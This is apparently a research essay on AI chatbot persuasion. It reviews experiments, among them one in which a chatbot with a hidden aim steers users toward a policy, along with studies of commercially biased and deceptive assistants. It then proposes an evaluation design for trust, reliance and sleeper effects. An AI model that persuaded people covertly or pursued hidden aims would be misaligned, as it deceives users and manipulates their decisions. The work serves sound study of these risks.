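The covert effect could well be zero. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people. A simple comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. Even at the upper end of the range, the covert effect would be about a third as large as the overt one.

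Timing probably favoured the overt conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But fading can't explain most of the gap. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect.

The small average could mean that most people discussed the policy with the chatbot and ignored its arguments, or that very few discussed it but those who did were easily persuaded. For example, if only 9% of people had a conversation about the policy that moved them by 0.36, and the rest had none, the average would be about 0.03. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how often the policy came up, which the headline results don't include. The secrecy probably didn't weaken the arguments, since Costello and colleagues found that telling people about an AI's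 aim made little difference to its effect.

### Whether experiments exaggerate AI's influence

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) had reached a similar view without a field experiment. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, he points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that out-persuades experts, and argues that there is no evidence of it working in the real world. The challenge is fair, but covert persuasion would leave few public traces even if it worked. Kalla's experiment is much stronger evidence because Kalla looked for an effect and measured how small it was.

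According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the hard part is getting people's attention in the first place. Experimenters pay people to sit down with a chatbot and discuss politics, and most people do not spend their evenings that way. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In simple terms:

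average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

In experiments that assign people to a conversation, nearly everyone has it, so these studies mainly measure its effect on those who take part. Outside the laboratory, the share of people who have such a conversation may be tiny. AI could still be useful for campaigns. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter with an LLM at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

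The objection also applies more to some subjects than others. Few people ask a chatbot about economic policy in an ordinary week, but many ask about their health, money or relationships, and they are already paying attention when they do. In the opening survey of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. An assistant with a hidden commercial aim would have far more chances to recommend a pension than Kalla's chatbot had to discuss the economy. Users can also start an openly persuasive conversation themselves by asking which party to vote for, though a chatbot can't force them into one.

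However often the topic comes up, people who keep their opinion of a policy may still come to trust the chatbot or defer to it more. The results that Kalla emphasises cover attitudes to the policy, not trust, reliance or amount of use. Measuring trust in all three groups would have shown whether the hidden agenda damaged it. It wouldn't have shown how eight weeks with a chatbot affects trust, because every group had one, so any increase from ordinary use wouldn't have shown up as a difference between them.

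A fourth group could have tested this directly by having the openly persuasive conversation on the first day. If the same conversation moved people further after eight weeks of everyday help than on the first day, the help would have made the AI more persuasive. The 0.36 includes any such gain, since it came after eight weeks of ordinary use, but without the extra group the size of the gain is unknown.

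This is a reason to measure trust, but it doesn't show that trust rose. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students who never learned whether their adviser was right followed its advice about as readily at the end as at the start. Eight weeks of unremarkable answers could have just as little effect. Attachment did change over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but that study required participants to talk with the AI every weekday. People who choose when to use a chatbot may talk with it far less, so the objection about exposure also applies to secondary outcomes.

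### What usage logs can't show about cause

Companies that run chatbots record what people ask and how often they come back. These usage logs cover people who chose to use the chatbot and were not trying to please an experimenter. Researchers could use the logs to measure how often economic policy comes up in ordinary conversation. They could also check whether someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet is asking for advice about a divorce a few months later, which would be a sign of growing reliance.

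In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others to have turned to it for companionship or emotional support. A company's logs would presumably show much the same pattern, but not the reason for it. Frequent use may lead people to seek comfort from a chatbot, or lonely people may use chatbots more for everything. Kirk and colleagues could attribute part of the demand for companionship to the AI's behaviour only because they randomly assigned participants to different versions of it.

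Logs also leave out people who have stopped using the chatbot. Suppose half of a chatbot's users follow its advice 40% of the time and the other half follow it 80% of the time, for an average of 60%. If half of the more sceptical group, a quarter of all users, give up on the chatbot, the average among those who remain rises to 67%, although nobody has become more trusting. A company that saw this rise might mistake it for growing trust.

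Even for users who stay, the logs cover only what happens in the conversation. They may include a message that the assistant drafted to a user's estranged brother, but they don't show whether the user sent it, changed it or asked a friend first. A change in users' behaviour over several weeks may also reflect a model update during that time, a news story or the time of year. A company could separate these causes by giving different versions to randomly chosen users over the same period, but that would be an experiment that uses the logs to measure outcomes.

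## How to measure the secondary outcomes

To learn whether a persuasive conversation changes how much people trust an assistant or rely on it later, researchers need experiments that measure those changes as outcomes, and few have run them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies of AI persuasion, and its current version covers work up to October 2025. It sorts the measured outcomes into six kinds: belief change, attitude change, intentions and actions, detection of AI sources or misinformation, how persuasive a message seems, and computed features of the text. Trust in AI and later reliance have no category of their own, partly because the survey excluded papers that measured only effects adjacent to persuasion.

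Researchers could fill most of this gap with methods they already use. The table sets out one possible evaluation, with the high-speed railway as the topic.

| Step | What happens | Published method | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First questions | People rate the railway plan and their general trust in AI | Both ratings, as in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand | A random quarter skip the trust question |
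| 2. Conversation | Each person has a persuasive conversation, a neutral one or none | Comparisons of two such groups | All three groups, with trust as a main result |
| 3. Second questions | People repeat the ratings and judge the assistant | Existing scales | None |
| 4. New task | People answer unrelated questions with advice | Right and wrong advice, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues | Advice from a familiar and an unfamiliar assistant |
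| 5. Follow-up | People return after one week or five | Delayed opinion ratings | Delayed trust ratings and a second advice task |
| 6. Debriefing | Researchers explain the study and ask about trust again | Trust ratings after a debriefing, as in the study by Smith and colleagues | Random timing of the debriefing |

### What the three groups separate

The persuasive group talks with an assistant that argues for or against the railway. The neutral group talks with the same assistant about how canal locks work. The third group spends the same time writing about their week. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* used a similar control, comparing AI conversations with keeping a journal.

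Suppose general trust in AI rises by 5 points out of 100 in the persuasive group, 4 in the neutral group and 1 in the group that wrote.

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive minus neutral | 1 point | The effect of the attempt to persuade |
| Neutral minus none | 3 points | The effect of an ordinary conversation with the assistant |
| Persuasive minus none | 4 points | The whole effect of the persuasive conversation |

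The 1-point rise among people who only wrote must come from something else, such as answering the same question twice. Without the neutral group, a researcher would find a 4-point effect and might attribute all of it to persuasion.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the retitled version of the article on conspiracy theories, explains why the study had no group that talked with an AI about something unrelated. In earlier experiments, such conversations had hardly changed people's beliefs. That justifies omitting the group when the outcome is belief in a conspiracy theory, but ordinary use of an AI can change trust in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party,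 and gave a random selection of them advice written by an AI. Those who got the advice became more confident in the AI, although the advice was not meant to change their minds about anything.

In one study, researchers removed an important step from each piece of advice, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss that step. Participants also became more confident in themselves, which is a reason to add a question about self-confidence. Someone who leaves a conversation surer of their own judgement may check the next answer less carefully, even if their trust in the assistant has not changed.

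The neutral conversation has to resemble the persuasive one in length, tone and amount of information. Earlier researchers used chats about recycling or about cats and dogs, which work well as controls for opinions. But an assistant has little chance to seem knowledgeable in a chat about pets, so comparing trust between the groups would mix the effect of persuasion with the effect of hearing many facts. In a conversation about canal locks, the assistant has something to explain. A fourth group could hear a balanced account of the arguments about the railway, which would show whether one-sidedness itself matters but would need a third more participants.

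Choosing the assistant's side at random would also help. Orchinik and Rand's models argued against participants' views unless those views were near the middle of the scale. With a random side, researchers can tell whether an assistant loses trust by trying to persuade people or only by disagreeing with them.

### Questions about trust, warmth and competence

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 scales for trust in automated systems, along with many single questions that researchers had written for individual studies. Using an existing scale makes results easier to compare across studies.

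| Outcome | Measure | Sample items | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in AI | One item from a scale of attitudes to AI | "I trust artificial intelligence" | 0 to 10 |
| Trust in the assistant | Short Trust in Automation Scale (three items) | "I can trust the AI assistant"; "The AI assistant is reliable" | 1 to 7 |
| Perceived warmth | Five adjectives | Friendly, well-intentioned, sincere | 1 to 7 |
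| Perceived competence | Six adjectives | Capable, intelligent, skilful | 1 to 7 |

The item on general trust comes from a five-item questionnaire used in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*. A single item is quick to answer but noisy. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents a six-item index, validated with 1,000 Americans, that separates trust based on judgement from trust based on feeling. People who had never used an LLM scored lower on this index than users did, so an evaluation also needs to record how often each person uses AI.

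Some popular questionnaires measure general attitudes toward AI rather than trust in what a chatbot says. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* describes one such 20-item scale, and a person who doubts everything a chatbot tells them could still agree with items such as "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence".

McGrath and colleagues built the short scale for trust in a particular assistant from the three best-performing items of an older 12-item scale. They tested it by describing to participants an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In one test, the assistant either ranked the plans by quality or put paying companies first without saying so. People rated the honest assistant 5.30 out of 7 on average and the dishonest one 2.92. The scale also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendations, but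 they didn't have to act on those recommendations.

None of the three items mentions honesty. The scale evidently detects dishonesty anyway, but a low score doesn't show whether an assistant seemed dishonest or merely bad at its job. That difference matters in a persuasion study, so it would be worth adding items from the longer scale, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system has integrity". *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) instead used an 11-item scale that gives one score for how well an assistant works and another for its goodwill and honesty. Goodwill and honesty correlated at 0.97 in that study, so scoring them separately would add almost nothing.

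A question about AI in general cannot replace one about the assistant. In the last two studies by McGrath and colleagues, people's general tendency to trust machines correlated at only 0.31 and 0.24 with their trust in the assistant on the short scale.

The adjectives for warmth and competence come from research by Fiske and colleagues. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* applied them to robots but dropped "trustworthy" from the warmth list, because a warmth score that includes trust will correlate with trust. The same reason applies to studies of chatbots.

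People in the first two groups can answer all these questions right after the conversation. People in the third group have not used the assistant yet, so they can rate only AI in general.

### Advice on an unrelated task

Psychologists often study reliance with the judge-adviser method. A person, called the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. Jones and colleagues used a version of this with conversations and varied how often the adviser was right. Here the adviser's record has to be the same for everyone, since the aim is to find out what the railway conversation did. One version would work like this:

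1. Each person answers 24 two-choice questions about science and probability, and rates their confidence in each answer.
2. Software picks four questions they got right and four they got wrong, with similar confidence, and prepares advice that contradicts each answer. The advice is therefore wrong four times and right four times.
3. The assistant from the railway conversation gives half of each kind of advice. An assistant with a different name and appearance gives the other half.
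4. The assistants also agree with the person on four more questions, so that they don't seem contrary.
5. The person gives final answers and earns a small bonus for each correct one, but learns the right answers only at the end of the study.

Both assistants give advice written in advance, and the name each person meets first is random. If people follow both assistants more after a persuasive conversation, they have probably become more willing to follow AI in general. If they follow only the familiar one more, the change is specific to that assistant. People who had no conversation provide a baseline, since both assistants are new to them.

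The questions need testing beforehand. When Jones and colleagues tried theirs on 90 students, the share of correct answers per question ranged from 19% to 88%. A question that almost everyone gets right or wrong is of little use, because the software could rarely find both kinds of disagreement on it.

The task should also be short, because people can learn to distrust the adviser while doing it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed a deceptive LLM less and less over successive questions, while a truthful one kept its influence. A researcher can check for this learning by analysing the first disagreement separately.

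Some questions have a number as their answer. For these, researchers can calculate how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight given to advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone guesses that wind supplies 40% of a region's electricity. The assistant says 70%, and the person settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 0.5, so they moved halfway to the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 would mean they ignored the advice, and 1 would mean they adopted it completely.

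The formula gives unreliable weights when the advice is close to the first guess. If a person starts at 40, hears 42 and ends at 46, the weight is 3, although they moved only six points. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the guess. Researchers can set a minimum distance between guess and advice, or limit weights to the range from 0 to 1 and check whether this changes the result. Averages can also mislead, since an average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

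With two-choice questions, the simplest measure is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the assistant's answer. *Personalized to Persuade* used this logic for decisions about the flood budget, where no answer was correct. Where there is a correct answer, researchers can also measure calibration:

calibration = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice

The following invented results show why both measures are needed.

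| Group | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Follows all advice more | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Follows only right advice more | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Follows only wrong advice more | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

People in the second row defer more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. The last two rows show the same average increase in following advice but opposite effects on calibration.

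A calibration score means little without a comparison group. In a two-choice task, advice that contradicts a person's first answer is right only when that answer was wrong, and the questions people get wrong may have especially tempting wrong answers. Comparing randomly assigned groups on the same set of questions avoids this problem.

### When more deference is an improvement

Following an assistant more often is harmful only if the advice is bad enough. Suppose a conversation makes people 6 percentage points more likely to adopt the assistant's answer when they disagree, whether the assistant is right or wrong. Over 20 disagreements in which the assistant is right 18 times, we would expect:

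- extra switches to a right answer: 18 × 0.06 = 1.08
- extra switches to a wrong answer: 2 × 0.06 = 0.12

The person ends up with about one more correct answer. If the assistant is right in only 10 of the 20 disagreements, both figures are 0.6 and there is no gain. If it is right in fewer than 10, the extra deference leaves the person with fewer correct answers.

This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a wrong switch does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might with the dose of a medicine, then 0.12 wrong switches cancel out 1.08 right ones, even when the assistant is right 90% of the time.

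Whether deference helps also depends on the assistant's accuracy in disagreements, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. If an assistant is right on 90% of two-choice questions, a person is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated, then in 100 questions the assistant will be right and the person wrong 18 times on average, and the reverse 8 times. The assistant is therefore right in 18 of 26 disagreements, or 69%. At that rate, the extra deference in the example gains the person about half a correct answer. An expert who is right more often than the assistant would get fewer answers right by deferring more.

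An evaluation should publish the rates for right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can account for how accurate the assistant is and how harmful errors are in their own case. Even if the assistant is usually right in real use, the experiment can give equal amounts of right and wrong advice so that both rates are reasonably precise.

Opinions about a railway can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers can't say whether greater deference to the assistant on political questions makes people more accurate. They can still report how much it increases the assistant's influence.

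### How many people the study needs

Trust is the expensive outcome. The difference in trust between people who heard an AI promote a conspiracy theory and people who heard it refute one was about 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. When *d* is 0.09, the formula gives about 1,940 people per group, or 5,820 for three groups.

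Asking about trust beforehand greatly reduces the number of people the study needs. If the first rating has a correlation of *r* with the second, adjusting for it multiplies that number by 1 − *r*². With *r* at 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, and about 990 people per group are enough. That correlation seems realistic for ratings taken minutes apart, since the *p*-value of .028 that Costello and colleagues obtained with 1,092 people implies roughly 0.75 to 0.8. Over several weeks it would probably be lower. At 0.5, the study would need about 1,450 people per group to answer the follow-up, and more at the start to allow for dropout.

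Most studies are far too small to detect small effects on secondary outcomes such as trust. Smith and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.35 on belief, which required 130 people per group, and ended up with nearly twice as many. A simple comparison of two groups of 130 would detect a trust effect of 0.09 only about one time in nine, so a nonsignificant result from a study of that size is weak evidence that trust didn't change.

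The advice task needs fewer people because each person makes several decisions. Detecting a rise from 50% to 56% in how often people follow advice would take about 1,080 people per group with one disagreement per person. It would take about 325 with eight disagreements per person, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions. Detecting a 6-point change in calibration would take about 440. The last two figures depend on the assumed correlation, which a pilot study could measure.

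In a pooled analysis of Costello and colleagues' four experiments, each extra standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with 5.4 more points of difference between the AI's effects when arguing for and against a theory. At that rate, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations in trust would add about half a point, and even that may be too high because the association may not be causal. A researcher with a limited budget could reasonably design the study around the advice task and accept that it will detect only larger changes in trust. Small changes would justify a bigger study mainly if they add up over many conversations, and it may be cheaper to test that directly by giving people more conversations.

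### A sleeper test for AI conversations

A message that people doubt is most likely to gain influence later if they notice the reason for doubt and that reason comes after the arguments. Testing this with an AI requires four groups.

| Group | Order in the first session |
|---|---|
| No warning | Persuasive conversation, trust rating, opinion |
| Warning before | Warning, persuasive conversation, trust rating, opinion |
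| Warning after | Persuasive conversation, warning, trust rating, opinion |
| Neutral | Neutral conversation, trust rating, opinion |

Orchinik and Rand's warning is a good starting point because it roughly halved persuasion when people read it before the conversation. Researchers could change the same text to the past tense and show it afterward. They would have to check in a pilot study that it still reduces persuasion when shown then, since otherwise there would be no lost influence to recover.

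A random half of the participants return after one week, and the other half after five weeks. AI persuasion fades so much within a month that a single late follow-up could miss a temporary rise. Each person returns only once because people who answer the same question several times may repeat their earlier answers.

At the follow-up, people give their opinion of the railway before they rate the assistant again and answer a source-memory question, such as "Where did you hear these arguments, and what did you learn about the source?" If the memory question came first, it would remind them of the warning and could restore their doubts.

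Suppose the results look like this, measured as the difference from the neutral group:

| Group | First day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 points | 6 points |
| Warning after | 3 points | 5 points |

The warned group's rise from 3 to 5 points would be an absolute sleeper effect, and the narrowing of the gap between the groups from 7 points to 1 would be a relative one. The relative effect is much easier to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and the two ratings correlate at 0.7, detecting a 6-point narrowing takes about 165 people per group, while detecting a 2-point rise takes about 1,470. A study with a few hundred people per group could therefore show whether a warning wears off, but it would be unlikely to show whether the AI's influence grows.

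Repeating the trust rating would give some evidence about why opinions rise. If trust in the assistant recovers at the same time, people's doubts may have faded. If people still distrust the assistant and remember the warning, but their opinions have risen, they have more likely stopped connecting the arguments with their source. As with the older memory tests, neither pattern would be conclusive.

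### Doubts about ratings and repeated questions

Trust ratings may not reflect how people act on advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* gives good evidence for this concern. Participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy, rational and convincing than human ones, but gave about the same amount to charity with either adviser or none. This was even though the model, when given the donation decision directly, gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts.

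The advice task is the main answer to this objection, because it records what people do when money depends on their choice. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* also pairs a trust questionnaire with a test of whether people accept answers. But the advice task is not a better measure of trust than the ratings. People can follow advice because they are tired or have no better idea, and they can trust an assistant they have no reason to consult. Where ratings and behaviour disagree, the evaluation should report both without treating either as the correct measure.

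Trust ratings also can't show that trust caused the behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* asked about trust after people had made their decisions, and acknowledges that the associations it found do not establish trust as a mechanism. Someone who has just followed an assistant's advice may report trusting it in order to seem consistent. Randomizing the order, so that half the participants rate their trust before the advice task and half after it, would show how much each measure affects the other.

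Asking about trust both before and after a conversation may also lead participants to guess that the researchers expect a change. This will bias comparisons between groups only if the guess affects some groups' answers more than others', for example if people are more likely to act on it after an assistant has argued with them. To test for this, researchers could have a random quarter of each group skip the first trust question. If the persuasive conversation has a similar effect on their trust, asking twice probably had little influence on the results. Estimates for this quarter will be less precise without a first rating, but the other three-quarters will still have one.

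As a simpler precaution, Smith and colleagues put other questions between participants' first belief ratings and the conversation, so that the ratings would be less fresh in their minds.

### Many outcomes and missing people

If a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance threshold and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40%. Evaluations of secondary outcomes are especially prone to these false positives because they measure many things. Researchers usually address this by naming a main outcome for each question before collecting data and applying a stricter threshold to the rest.

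Smith and colleagues divided the significance threshold by the number of comparisons within each family of related outcomes. If trust were one of four outcomes in a family, the threshold would fall from 5% to 1.25%, and the number of people needed per group would rise from about 990 to 1,400. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used a simulation to adjust for all its comparisons together. This method usually loses less precision because it accounts for the tendency of errors in related comparisons to occur together.

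Dropout is a more serious threat, because the people who leave may be the ones the assistant annoyed. Orchinik and Rand lost about 1% of participants after random assignment in their first experiment, but around 10% in their second. Even a small difference in dropout between groups could bias the results. Suppose 12% of the persuasive group and 8% of the neutral group leave, and the extra 4% would have rated their trust 30 points lower than the people who stayed. The persuasive group's average would then be about 1.2 points too high, which is half the size of the trust effect the study is trying to find.

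Researchers can reduce the bias from dropout by asking about trust as soon as the conversation ends, and by paying people who leave early to answer that one question. They should also report how the result would change if those who left had become much more distrustful.

Leaving the conversation can itself be an outcome. Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages, so their participants could not leave a manipulative assistant without dropping out of the study. They recommend that future studies let people end the conversation freely and record when and why they do.

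### How the debriefing changes the answer

Researchers owe an explanation, or debriefing, to anyone they have misled, but the debriefing can change the outcome they want to measure. Suppose someone rates their trust in AI at 60 before a conversation, 64 after it and 57 after learning that the assistant had a hidden aim. The conversation added 4 points and the debriefing took away 7, but a researcher who asks only at the beginning and the end will find a loss of 3 points and may blame the conversation. Within a single session, the solution is to ask at all three points.

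Behaviour may change less than ratings do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people learned which products were sponsored, then chose whether to keep the book they had picked or take cash. The share keeping the book fell by 3.2 percentage points in one condition and by 1.2 points in another, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that a debriefing undoes all of a conversation's effects, and they have both ethical and scientific reasons to measure what remains.

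Timing the debriefing is harder when follow-ups run for several weeks. If researchers debrief everyone on the first day, the later ratings show the combined effect of the conversation and the debriefing. If they wait until the end, they leave people misled for weeks.

The researchers could avoid most of the risk of misleading people by choosing a policy with honest arguments on both sides, such as a new railway, and telling the assistant to use only accurate ones. When Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o that instruction, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect on belief also fell, from 11.9 points to 4.6, but an assistant should have less need of falsehoods when arguing about a railway. It could still mislead people by leaving things out, so the researchers would have to check the conversations and promptly correct any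 serious error.

Consent can address some of what remains. Jones and colleagues told participants at the start that the study involved some deception and that a full explanation would follow. This notice may make people slightly warier, but it would do so in every group.

With these safeguards, an ethics board might allow researchers to vary when they debrief participants. Researchers would debrief half of the persuasive group at the end of the first session and the other half after the follow-up. Comparing the two halves at the follow-up would show how the debriefing affects trust over time, and results from the half not yet debriefed would show how long the conversation's effect lasts. Topics such as health or personal finance are unsuitable because participants could act on one-sided advice before the debriefing.

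If the board refuses any delay, the researchers can still follow the other two groups. Nobody misled the people who talked about canal locks or wrote about their week, so their later ratings can show whether one ordinary conversation with an AI has a lasting effect on trust.
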